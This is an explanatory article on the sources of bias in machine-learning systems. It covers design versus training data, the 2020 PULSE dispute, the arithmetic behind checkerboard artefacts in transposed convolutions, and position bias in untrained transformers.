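# Where bias in machine-learning systems comes from: model design and training data

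## Two meanings of bias and two places it can start

In machine learning, a program derives its rule for a task from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Some of the program's mistakes are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same form or affect the same people. Engineers and critics call this bias, and they look for its cause in two places. One is the design of the system. Certain image generators, for example, leave a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures because of how one step does its arithmetic. The other is the training data, the examples the program learns from. A face recognition system trained mostly on light-skinned faces may fail more often on dark-skinned ones.

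### Networks, weights and convolutions

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations arranged in layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results on. The output of the last layer is the answer, which may be a name, a probability or a new image.

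Before training, the developer chooses the network's architecture, which consists of its layers, how they connect and what operation each performs. The weights start as random numbers, so an untrained network turns inputs into outputs, but not useful ones. During training, a formula called the loss function scores how wrong each output is, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After many rounds, the weights reflect the regularities in the training data that helped lower the score. The architecture, loss function and optimiser are design choices, as is anything else the developer decides other than the training data, such as how the network is later compressed or how its numbers are turned into a finished output.

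Image-processing networks rely heavily on convolution layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each stop it multiplies the values under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds the products to get a single number. Kernel size is the width of the patch under the kernel, and stride is the distance between stops. For example, a kernel of size 3 with weights 1, 0, −1 can slide along a row of six points with brightness 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9. At stride 1 it makes four stops and yields 0, −4, −4, 0. The output is nonzero only around the edge, where the brightness changes. At stride 2 it makes two stops and yields a shorter row, 0, −4. Image generators also need upsampling steps, which turn a small grid into a larger one.

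### Four senses of one word

In the formula for a layer, bias is a number. A unit with one input computes *wx* + *b*, where *x* is the input and *w* is its weight. Engineers call *b* the bias because it shifts the result by a fixed amount whatever the input, not because it makes the result wrong or unfair.

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the sampling. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), a philosophical paper on whether algorithms themselves can be biased, gives the example of a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a bulletin board, so that tall people sign up more often. If the resulting samples average 210 cm in a population that averages 170 cm, the estimate is 40 cm too high, and repeating the survey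 with the sheet in the same place will not help. This selection bias makes the survey inaccurate without treating anyone unfairly.

Inductive bias is the preference a learning method has for some solutions over others before it is given any data, and every learner needs it. Suppose a program must learn a yes-or-no rule about three on-off switches, which have eight possible settings. After the program is given the right answers for five settings, eight rules still fit, because each of the three remaining settings could be yes or no. For each of those settings, half of the eight rules give yes and half give no, so the program needs a prior preference to choose an answer, such as a preference for rules that ignore as many switches as possible. A convolution builds in this kind of preference by applying the same weights at every position, so it treats an edge on the left of a picture exactly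 like an edge on the right.

In the news, bias usually means unfair treatment of people. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, counted a system as biased in this moral sense if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or assigns them something undesirable, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a broader definition that includes inaccurate or otherwise unequal performance according to race, gender or other attributes. An outsider can measure group unfairness, which is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups. How much a given difference matters morally depends on its consequences. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics course. All but one of about 80 students with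 names in Z were Asian, but they had the same desks and light as everyone else, and nobody was disadvantaged. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards also assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically, and then hired teachers too slowly. Children whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

### What kind of bias, and where it comes from

Discussions of bias in machine learning tend to conflate the kind of bias a system shows with its cause. The bias may be unfairness to a group, or it may be an artefact, meaning a systematic pattern in the output that comes from the computation and not from the thing the system models. Either kind can come from the system's design or from its training data. The checkerboard is an artefact that comes from the architecture, while the face recognition system's unfairness comes from its data, and the other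 two combinations also occur.

Blur in enlarged photographs comes from the design of the program that enlarges them. Many detailed pictures shrink to the same coarse one, so the program has to choose among them. Developers long trained such programs to minimise mean squared error, the average squared difference between the output and the true picture, point by point. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) showed in *PULSE* that the output with the lowest expected error is the weighted average of all the realistic pictures that shrink to the input. Consider a point that is black (0) in half of those pictures and white (1) in the other half. A guess of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a guess of mid-grey has 0.25, so training pushes the program towards grey and fine texture is lost. Their derivation assumes an unlimited supply of photographs, so more data would not bring the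 detail back. They note that changing the architecture alone would not help either, because the blur comes from the loss function, in this case mean squared error.

Menon and colleagues, then at Duke University, built a tool that avoids the blur. PULSE takes an existing image generator, StyleGAN, which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA had trained on a collection of face photographs called Flickr-Faces-HQ. It then searches among the generator's possible outputs for a face that shrinks to the blurred input. This gives a sharp result and also an example of an artefact from data. As The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t) …* (2020) pointed out, a user can feed the tool a crying emoji and get a high-resolution version back. The generator learnt from photographs of human faces, so lifelike features turn up that the drawing never had. (The decision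 to search only among the generator's faces was a design choice, so even this example is not quite pure.)

Software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph is the familiar example of unfairness that comes from data. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial products were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Stinson repeats the usual explanation, that the training sets contained too few Black and female faces.

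Unfairness can also come from design when nobody is missing from the data. Stinson takes her example from work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a basic method that sorts points into *k* clusters by placing *k* centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose 100 people are at position 0 on a line, 100 are at position 10 and two are at position 30, and there are two centres to place. The lowest total comes from putting one centre at 0 and the other at about 10.4, the average position of everyone else. That total is about 784, of which the two people at 30 account for about 769. If those two had a centre to themselves, the other 200 would have to share one at position 5, and the total would be 5,000. The method therefore leaves the small group far from any centre, although every record is present and correct. Ghadiri and colleagues changed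 the quantity that the method minimises, and each group got its own centre. Still, the outcome depends on the size of the groups as well as on the formula, since 200 people at position 30 would have got their own centre without any change to the method.

### Older and finer divisions

Friedman and Nissenbaum had sorted the sources of unfair bias differently, into three types. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who design a system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from constraints and technical decisions, such as a screen too small to show all the options or a vague concept turned clumsily into formal rules. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often some time after the design is complete, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

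This division is still the usual starting point, but Stinson finds it too coarse and shows why with Street Bump, a smartphone app that registered potholes during car rides and reported them to a central system for road repairs. Smartphones were more common in rich neighbourhoods, so the app reported more potholes there. All three labels fit this case, because the inequality existed before the app did, the app depended on a technology that only some phones had, and its designers had misjudged who would use it.

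Stinson proposes separating the question of where in a system a bias sits from the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for it. To locate bias, she goes through the stages of building a system: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model and putting it to use. To assess responsibility, she borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one ought to have noticed. Locating a bias does little to settle who is responsible for it. Careless people may produce a skewed dataset, but so may careful people in a field with few alternatives, and programmers with the best intentions can build an unfair model.

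Stinson's clearest case of bias in model building is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic had cancelled their final exams. An algorithm adjusted teachers' grades, relying heavily on each school's past results. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for any of its pupils, however good they were. Grades at state schools in poor areas fell on average, while those at fee-paying schools rose. Stinson does not blame the training data, because the record covered every school and exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' marks. The record did reflect the class differences of earlier years, but the model made a school's past results a limit on the grades its individual pupils could get.

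### The dispute of June 2020

These distinctions would have helped in a Twitter quarrel in June 2020, when an easy-to-run version of PULSE began to circulate. On 20 June a user gave it a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. Other users got white-looking faces from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to a comment about the dangers of biased AI by writing, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the generator had learnt from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on data from Senegal would make everyone look African.

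Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She had acknowledged the need for more diverse datasets in a tutorial at a computer vision conference that year. Many people now understood that need, she said, but unfortunately their understanding did not extend to the social and structural problems.

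LeCun's position was narrower than his opening sentence suggested. In the thread, which Andrey Kurenkov later collected for The Gradient, LeCun said he had been talking about this particular tool. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features (the measurements a system works from), the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he held that data had become the main one. Engineers chose the features of older systems by hand, and those choices introduced bias, whereas current networks learn their own features from raw input. He argued that picking one standard type of network over another would not bias a system towards people of a certain type. He also thought the issue was more pressing for engineers with a product in use than for researchers with a paper, and this claim angered people about as much as the original tweet had.

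Several researchers disputed the technical claim. Yoav Goldberg wrote that some systems are biased regardless of data and that others amplify a small bias in it. Maxim Raginsky objected that researchers normally explain what a network learns by the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, and could not drop that view when discussing bias. El Mahdi El Mhamdi offered a thought experiment in which a system trained on the whole American population with average squared error would make almost everyone look white, while a loss that favours the median might make more people look Black. The artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, and obtained more varied faces from the same blurred picture of Obama. He concluded that the fault lay with PULSE's way of selecting a face, though he showed only a handful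 of pictures and himself warned against judging an algorithm from a few samples.

Deborah Raji, who works on accountability in AI, saw an earlier failure than any of these. She told The Verge that not testing the tool on people of colour was astounding negligence. In Stinson's terms, that is a claim about responsibility, and it holds whichever part of the software is at fault.

Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, gives a sociologist's reading of the affair. He notes that the participants had very different, unstated ideas of what bias is, and explains why a remark about data could cause such offence. Saying that the bias is in the data can place its source outside AI, and so outside what AI researchers are responsible for. Critics had been objecting to that argument for years. LeCun apologised on 25 June for how he had communicated. Gebru did not accept that he had acknowledged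 the problem, and within days LeCun had left Twitter.

Neither side had settled the technical question. PULSE's creators at first wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", but allowed that there might be other factors they did not know of. VentureBeat reported that an analysis of part of the training photographs had found far more white men and women than Black women, which makes LeCun's explanation plausible. His Senegalese example, however, was a prediction about an experiment that nobody in the exchange had run. If everyone did look white after training on one dataset and African after training on another, that would show that the data determine which faces the tool defaults to, but something in the generator or the search might still affect how strongly it defaults to the most common face. Menon and colleagues later tested several possible causes in a revised version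 of their paper, and *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (Hooker, 2021) argued more generally that a model's design also contributes to harm.

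## Why some convolution layers produce a repeating pattern

The PULSE dispute was hard to settle because the faces alone did not show which part of the system was at fault. The checkerboard pattern is an easier case because it follows from the arithmetic of one kind of layer, and anyone can derive it with a row of ones and no training data. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) saw the pattern in pictures from several then-recent image generators and explained it in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Most later work starts from their explanation.

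Such generators start from a small grid of numbers that roughly describes the picture, then enlarge the grid in steps. Many do this with a transposed convolution, also called deconvolution. An ordinary convolution turns a patch into one number, whereas a transposed convolution multiplies every weight in the kernel by one number and adds the resulting patch to the output. With a stride of 2, neighbouring patches start two places apart, so the grid roughly doubles in width and height. Where patches overlap, their values add up.

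### Uneven overlap

In a one-dimensional layer with stride 2, kernel size 3 and every weight equal to 1, each input adds to three outputs. Each input's patch starts two places after the previous one, so neighbouring patches overlap by one place. An input of four ones gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Away from the ends, the outputs alternate between two contributions and one, so a flat input produces a repeating pattern. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) work through the same example for sound, where the pattern is a high-pitched tone.

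In a picture, the overlap is uneven along both the rows and the columns, and the two effects multiply. With a 3×3 kernel of ones, rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1. The largest values are four times the smallest, compared with twice in the single row.

The overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size. With kernel size 4 and stride 2, every output away from the edges receives exactly two contributions. Some developers choose kernel sizes that are multiples of the stride to keep the overlap even. The audio generator MelGAN, for instance, has kernel sizes of 16, 16, 4 and 4 with strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2.

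### What the weights must satisfy

Counting contributions is only a first approximation, because a trained kernel has unequal weights. If the three weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, a constant input of 1 produces outputs that alternate between *a* + *c* and *b*, so the pattern disappears only if *b* = *a* + *c*. The weights ½, 1, ½ meet this condition and give 1 everywhere, so uneven overlap does not always produce a checkerboard.

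The pattern can also appear when the patches overlap evenly. With kernel size 4, stride 2 and weights *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the outputs alternate between *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, so the pattern disappears only if these sums are equal. Weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 give alternating outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, although each output receives two contributions. If the kernel size equals the stride, the patches do not overlap, and the output repeats the layer's weights. Even overlap makes a difference when the weights are equal, because the output is then flat for size 4 but ripples for size 3. Odena and colleagues found that generators with even overlap still showed the artefact, though it seemed milder.

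The condition extends to any stride *s*. If the kernel's weights are grouped by taking every *s*-th weight, the groups must have equal sums. Digital filter engineers published this rule in the 1990s. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, extended it to neural networks, in which a layer usually combines many input grids, called channels, and has a separate kernel for each. If every kernel meets the condition, the pattern is sure to vanish on flat inputs. A 3×3 kernel with stride 2 has four groups: the centre weight, the pair to its left and right, the pair above and below it, and the four corners. Making the four sums equal requires the nine weights to satisfy three equations.

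Rewriting the condition suggests a remedy. Any three weights with *b* = *a* + *c* have the form *p*, *p* + *q*, *q*. A layer with these weights gives the same result as writing every input value twice and then running an ordinary convolution with weights *p* and *q*. Writing each value twice is nearest-neighbour enlargement, the simplest way to double a picture's size. More generally, Sugawara and colleagues state that a kernel is free of the pattern exactly when it contains nearest-neighbour enlargement as a factor.

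A developer can therefore build the condition into the network by enlarging the input with nearest-neighbour interpolation and then convolving at stride 1. With weights *a*, *b* and *c*, a constant input of 1 then gives *a* + *b* + *c* at every output, whatever the weights are. Odena and colleagues recommended this order, which removed the checkerboard from their generators. It guarantees a uniform output only where the input is constant. A steady rise of 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which the convolution still has to smooth.

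### The same result in frequencies

A frequency spectrum describes the same row by the waves that add up to it. For *N* values *x*[0] to *x*[*N* − 1], the entry

X[*k*] = Σ *x*[*n*] e^(−2πi*kn*/*N*)

measures how much the row contains of a wave that completes *k* cycles from end to end. The entry X[0] is the constant part.

A transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to two simpler steps, which are to insert a zero after every value and then to run an ordinary convolution at stride 1. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, give a short proof that the inserted zeros copy the spectrum. The longer row has 2*N* places, and the old value *x*[*n*] now stands at place 2*n*. Its spectrum is

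X_up[*k*] = Σ *x*[*n*] e^(−2πi*k*(2*n*)/(2*N*)) = Σ *x*[*n*] e^(−2πi*kn*/*N*).

This is the original formula, except that *k* now runs up to 2*N* − 1. The exponential repeats every *N* values of *k*, so X_up[*k*] = X[*k* mod *N*], and the original spectrum appears twice.

The Fourier transform of a constant row has only one nonzero entry, at *k* = 0. Inserting the zeros adds a second entry of equal size at *k* = *N*. This is the highest frequency that 2*N* values can represent, a wave that changes sign at every step. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0 is the sum of ½, ½, ½, ½ and ½, −½, ½, −½. The kernel multiplies the constant part by *a* + *b* + *c* and the alternating part by *a* − *b* + *c*. The alternation disappears only if *a* − *b* + *c* = 0, which is the same condition as before, *b* = *a* + *c*.

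The frequency explanation also applies to inputs that are not flat. Every coarse pattern in the input gains a fine copy in the upper half of the new spectrum, and the kernel has to suppress all of these copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a learned kernel will do so. Nearest-neighbour enlargement uses a fixed kernel that cancels the highest frequency exactly but only weakens the frequencies near it, so it still leaves traces, though weaker ones.

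The copy of the constant part usually stands out most. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, proved the two-dimensional version of the result and showed that the strong constant part reappears at regular intervals in the spectrum and passes on to later layers. Layers help make it strong by adding learned constants to their outputs and often replacing negative values with zero, which pushes the average above zero. Afchar and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, trace the spurious tones in generated music to copies of the constant part, as Pons and colleagues did earlier for audio networks in general.

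### Several scales and strong colours

Most generators stack several upsampling layers, and each later layer enlarges the ripples left by earlier ones along with the rest of the image. Suppose a first layer turns a flat row into 2, 1, 2, 1, and a second layer has the same kernel of three ones. The second layer's output is 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, which alternates between higher and lower values and also repeats every four places. Stacked layers could in principle cancel each other's patterns, but Odena and colleagues found that they often compound the patterns instead. Zhang and colleagues saw traces of two successive upsampling steps in a generated face, whose spectrum had bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of its width and height.

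Many networks end with a layer of stride 1, which can weaken the pattern but does not always remove it. If such a layer averages neighbouring pairs, it turns a repeating 2, 1, 2, 1 into a constant 1.5. But it turns a repeating 3, 2, 3, 1 into 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2, which still varies over every four values.

In audio models, stacking layers produces a long series of tones. Encodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the number of values by 320. Afchar and colleagues count 161 frequencies at which the constant component then appears. Their formula for these frequencies depends on the strides and the sampling rate, not on the weights or the training data. To test it, they trained the audio model DAC four times. Two runs used the same music collection with different random starting points, and the other two used different collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in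 all four models, but their heights differed slightly. So the layout determines where the peaks can appear, and the learned weights affect how strong they are.

This regularity is useful for recognising generated music. Speeding up a track raises all its frequencies by the same factor, so older detectors miss the peaks they look for. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, built a detector that searches for the whole set of peaks at different speeds and estimates the change in speed. Such traces are still common in music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting generated music, includes a test in which a flat input comes out with regular ripples in its spectrum. The traces have become rarer in images. According to *S^2F-Net* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, newer generators use better upsampling, which has largely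 suppressed the fixed traces that early ones left.

Odena and colleagues noticed that the checkerboard tends to be most prominent in strong colours. Their explanation is that a layer's added constant alone can produce the average colour, without any ripple, but the kernel has to produce any difference from that average. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and alternate outputs multiply the input by 1.1 and 1.0. An input of 0.05 gives 0.555 and 0.55, a difference of 0.005. An input of 0.4, which produces a colour much further from the average, gives 0.94 and 0.90, a difference eight times as large. The researchers offered this explanation for what they saw in published pictures and did not measure the effect.

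### Why training often leaves the pattern in place

Training could find suitable weights, since they exist, but one obstacle is that the weights must satisfy an exact equality. Random starting weights almost never do, and the usual loss functions barely penalise small deviations from it. Suppose that the values in a picture run from 0 to 1 and that alternate points in a flat area differ by 0.02. Each point is then 0.01 from the right value, so its squared error is only 0.0001. A blurred detail that is off by 0.1 has a squared error a hundred times as large at each point. Sharpening the detail therefore reduces the mean squared error far more than removing the ripple, even if a viewer finds the ripple more obvious. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, consider it difficult in practice for an optimiser to satisfy the condition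 perfectly, and prefer to add a layer with fixed weights that enforces it.

The condition also restricts the layer, because a kernel of the form *p*, *p* + *q*, *q* has two adjustable numbers instead of three. Odena and colleagues describe this as a loss of capacity and add that balance is harder to achieve when many channels interact. An imbalance in one channel can cancel an opposite imbalance in another where both channels carry the same value, but the ripple returns where their values differ.

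Sometimes the training signal contains the pattern. The optimiser adjusts a generator using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each point of the output changed slightly. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), this signal comes through a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. If the discriminator's first layer is a convolution with stride 2 and kernel size 3, its windows overlap as the patches of a transposed convolution do. The layer covers some points of a row twice and their neighbours once, so the gradient is uneven too. Odena and colleagues tested this with a generator whose own layers made the checkerboard neither more nor less likely. A discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer led to strong artefacts, while one with an ordinary first layer led to very mild ones.

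The loss function matters in other programs as well. Sugawara and colleagues trained networks to enlarge photographs by a factor of four, some with mean squared error and others with a perceptual loss, which compares images using an image-recognition network instead of pixel by pixel. The checkerboard was worse with the perceptual loss. Uneven gradients could explain this, but so could the perceptual loss's tolerance of small errors in individual pixels, which mean squared error would penalize.

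Training partly corrects the problem. Aitken, Ledig and colleagues (2017), in *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution*, studied a layer equivalent to a transposed convolution with even overlap. Before training, this layer produces a pattern because its neighbouring outputs come from separate sets of random weights. They proposed starting all the sets from the same values so that the sums are equal before training begins, though nothing keeps them equal afterwards. For a kernel of size 4, this means *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*. Kernels initialised this way were much smoother than conventionally initialised ones during the first two million training updates. After eight million, the differences had shrunk, and the two kinds of kernel appeared to be converging on similar patterns.

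Pons and colleagues found that training repaired the problem less completely in networks that split a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. After training, versions with transposed convolutions scored among the best on the standard measure of sound quality. In informal listening, however, tones could still emerge, especially in silent passages and with sounds unlike the training music. The later layers had apparently learned to compensate for the pattern on familiar material, but its source remained. The training data therefore affect how well the network masks the artefact.

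### Tests of single upsampling units

The equal-sums condition deals with flat inputs. In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) examined the whole spectrum of real photographs. They shrank each photograph to half its width and height and trained a small network to restore it with a single upsampling unit, using mean squared error. The unit was either a transposed convolution or interpolation, which fills the new points from their neighbours, followed by a convolution. To compare the results, they added up the strength of all waves of the same fineness in each picture, whatever their direction, which gave a single curve from coarse to fine.

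Neither version reproduced the curve of the real photographs. The transposed convolution added a large amount of high-frequency content, which appeared as fine spurious texture. Interpolation produced too little, so the pictures looked blurred. Both errors arise after the zeros are inserted, which fills the upper half of the spectrum with copies. A learned kernel may let these copies through, while interpolation acts as a fixed averaging kernel that weakens high frequencies whether or not they belong in the picture.

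An ideal kernel for doubling the length of a row would keep everything below half of the highest frequency and remove everything above it. Three weights are too few for such a sharp cut. The linear interpolation weights ½, 1, ½ keep about 85% of a wave at a quarter of the highest frequency and let through about 15% of its copy at three quarters. Other symmetric sets of three weights change the height and steepness of the response, but it still changes gradually with frequency. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) reports that interpolation in audio also weakens frequencies that should stay and only partly removes the copies. In *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) explain that a larger kernel can approximate the ideal one better because the ideal kernel has ripples that never quite die out. They recommend transposed convolutions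 of 7×7 or more, but expect very large kernels to be harder to train.

Durall and colleagues then asked whether the convolutions after the upsampling step could learn to correct the spectrum if the loss function rewarded them for it. They added a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_generator + λ · L_spectral

The number λ sets how much the new term counts. For an image *M* points wide, the term is

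L_spectral = −1/(*M*/2 − 1) · Σ [R_i log G_i + (1 − R_i) log(1 − G_i)],

where R_i is the average strength of waves of fineness *i* in real photographs and G_i is their strength in the generated picture. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each part of the sum contributes least when G_i equals R_i, so the term penalises missing fine detail as well as excess.

With one 3×3 convolution after the upsampling step, the spectrum stayed wrong even when λ was large. Three in a row, which together cover a 7×7 patch, also failed. Three 5×5 convolutions, which cover 13×13, greatly reduced the error. The small kernels failed under the same loss, which shows that a better training objective does not help if the network's layout cannot make the correction.

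They applied the remedy to GANs that generate faces, replacing the final convolutions with three 5×5 ones and estimating the real curve from 1,000 photographs. The curves of generated and real faces then agreed closely. This experiment changed the layers and the loss together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Because the added loss term sums over all directions, a generator could still match the curve while its fine detail remained concentrated in the horizontal and vertical waves of a grid.

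Chandrasegaran and colleagues later found that most of the high-frequency discrepancy in GAN images disappears when the last upsampling step no longer inserts zeros, according to *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). The 2026 paper examines a small rise at the very end of the spectrum that persists in generators without a zero-inserting step. It links the rise to the nonlinear functions between layers, which create new, higher-frequency waves from the ones they receive.

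## What networks show before any training

Unlike the checkerboard, most patterns in a network's output have not been derived from the network's design. A quick way to test whether the design could be responsible for a pattern is to build the network, leave its weights at their random starting values and look for the pattern. If it is already there, the network did not learn it from data, because it has not been trained.

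This reasoning rules out only the training data. An untrained network's output still depends on its architecture, its random weights and the inputs the tester gives it. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi proved in *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) that an untrained classification network can put every input into the same class. Whether it does depends on the number of layers and the functions between them, but also on the dataset and how the developer prepares it.

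A network for images of only two points might compute 0.6 times the brightness of the first point minus 0.2 times the brightness of the second, where 0.6 and −0.2 are random weights. It answers A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. For two images with brightness (4, 6) and (6, 4), the results are 1.2 and 2.8, so it answers A both times. Many developers subtract the average brightness, here 5, before they use the images. The images then become (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the results are −0.8 and 0.8, and the network answers B for the first image and A for the second.

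With the opposite weights, −0.6 and 0.2, the network would have classified both original images as B. Testers can deal with chance effects like this by repeating the test with many sets of random starting weights and keeping only the patterns that recur. Repetition does not remove the influence of the inputs, because they are the same in every run.

### Checkerboards from random weights

The clearest evidence comes from image generators, some of which produce checkerboard patterns before any training. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* includes pictures from three GAN generators with random weights. The two that produced checkerboards used transposed convolution, one in its last two layers and the other only in its last layer. The third enlarged the image by interpolation and then convolved in every layer, and its pictures had no checkerboard before or after training.

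Such a generator takes random numbers as input, so neither training images nor test images can be the cause. A chance draw of weights is also an unlikely explanation, because random weights almost never meet the equal-sums condition that a transposed convolution needs.

Odena and colleagues concluded that the artefacts come from this way of building up an image, not from training against a discriminator. They also suggested that developers could learn a lot about good generator design by examining untrained networks.

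The untrained pictures do not confirm the part of their explanation that puts most of the blame on uneven overlap. In a simple case, the input is all ones and the weights are independent and random, with mean 0 and variance σ². With kernel size 3 (weights *a*, *b*, *c*) and stride 2, neighbouring outputs differ by *a* + *c* − *b*, which has variance 3σ². Adding a fourth weight *d* at the same stride makes the patches overlap evenly, but neighbouring outputs then differ by *a* + *c* − *b* − *d*, which has variance 4σ². An untrained layer with even overlap should therefore ripple at least as strongly as one with uneven overlap. The test is evidence against transposed convolution in general, but it cannot show that uneven overlap makes the problem worse.

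### How a transformer favours the start and the end

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, have a position bias that is harder to trace. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave several models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

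Many researchers attributed the U-shaped position bias to habits that models learned in training or to the way models encode token order. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the bias is present before training and comes from two features of the architecture.

Almost all language models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers for every token and update these lists layer by layer. The main operation is attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with larger weights for tokens that match it under a learned comparison. Causal masking restricts this average to the token itself and earlier tokens, so that the model can't copy the next word instead of predicting it. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, which preserves the token's own information alongside the information from other tokens.

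Before training, the comparison between tokens is random and the matches are weak, so attention at each position gives nearly equal weight to the current token and every earlier one. Chowdhury therefore treats attention as plain averaging. In a three-token text, the first position keeps its own content, the second becomes the average of the first two, and the third the average of all three.

After the first layer, token 1 makes up all of the first position, half of the second and a third of the third. A second layer averages the three positions again, so token 1's share of the last position becomes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18. Token 2's share is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18, and token 3's is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 2/18. The first token has the most influence because every position already contains some of it. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with attention alone, the first token's share approaches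 100% as the number of layers grows.

The residual connection restores some influence to the end. Suppose that each layer's output is half its own input and half the average. A quarter of the last position's final content has then been through no averaging, half has been through one round and a quarter has been through two. The shares are

- token 1: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 11/18 = 23/72
- token 2: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 5/18 = 17/72
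- token 3: 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/18 = 32/72.

The middle token now has the least influence, although nobody has trained anything.

### When the U appears

For a text of *L* tokens and a network of *H* layers, let α be the share of each layer's output that comes from averaging. Chowdhury's general formula, with its terms collected, gives the influence of token *j* on the last position as

C(*L* − 1, *j* − 1) · Σ (−1)^(*m* − *j*) · C(*L* − *j*, *m* − *j*) · (1 − α + α/*m*)^*H*,

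where the sum runs from *m* = *j* to *L*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Setting α to 1 gives averaging alone. For three tokens, the formula gives these shares, rounded to whole percentages:

| Layers | α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30% | 19% | 50% |

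Causal masking and residual connections do not guarantee a U-shaped pattern of influence. In a ten-layer network where averaging and the residual connection contribute equally, the first token has nearly all the influence. The U returns only when averaging contributes much less. In an untrained network, this balance, α, depends on how large the developer makes the random starting weights, so the layout of the layers alone does not determine the shape. Training then changes those weights.

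The rise at the end of the curve is also narrower than the three-token example suggests. With four tokens, two layers and equal shares, the influences are 49, 37, 31 and 75 out of 192, so the third token has the least influence. In this model, when the network has two or more layers, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, and only the last token can have more influence than the one before it. That rise cannot explain why models use the last document well, because in the usual test the question comes after the documents. The final token therefore belongs to the question or the instructions, and the answer appears earlier.

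### Comparing untrained and trained models

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, after giving it random weights. The test measured how much the scores for the next token would change if the numbers representing each earlier token changed slightly. In texts of 2,048 tokens, influence was high at the start and low through the middle, with a spike at the last token. Two sizes of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern.

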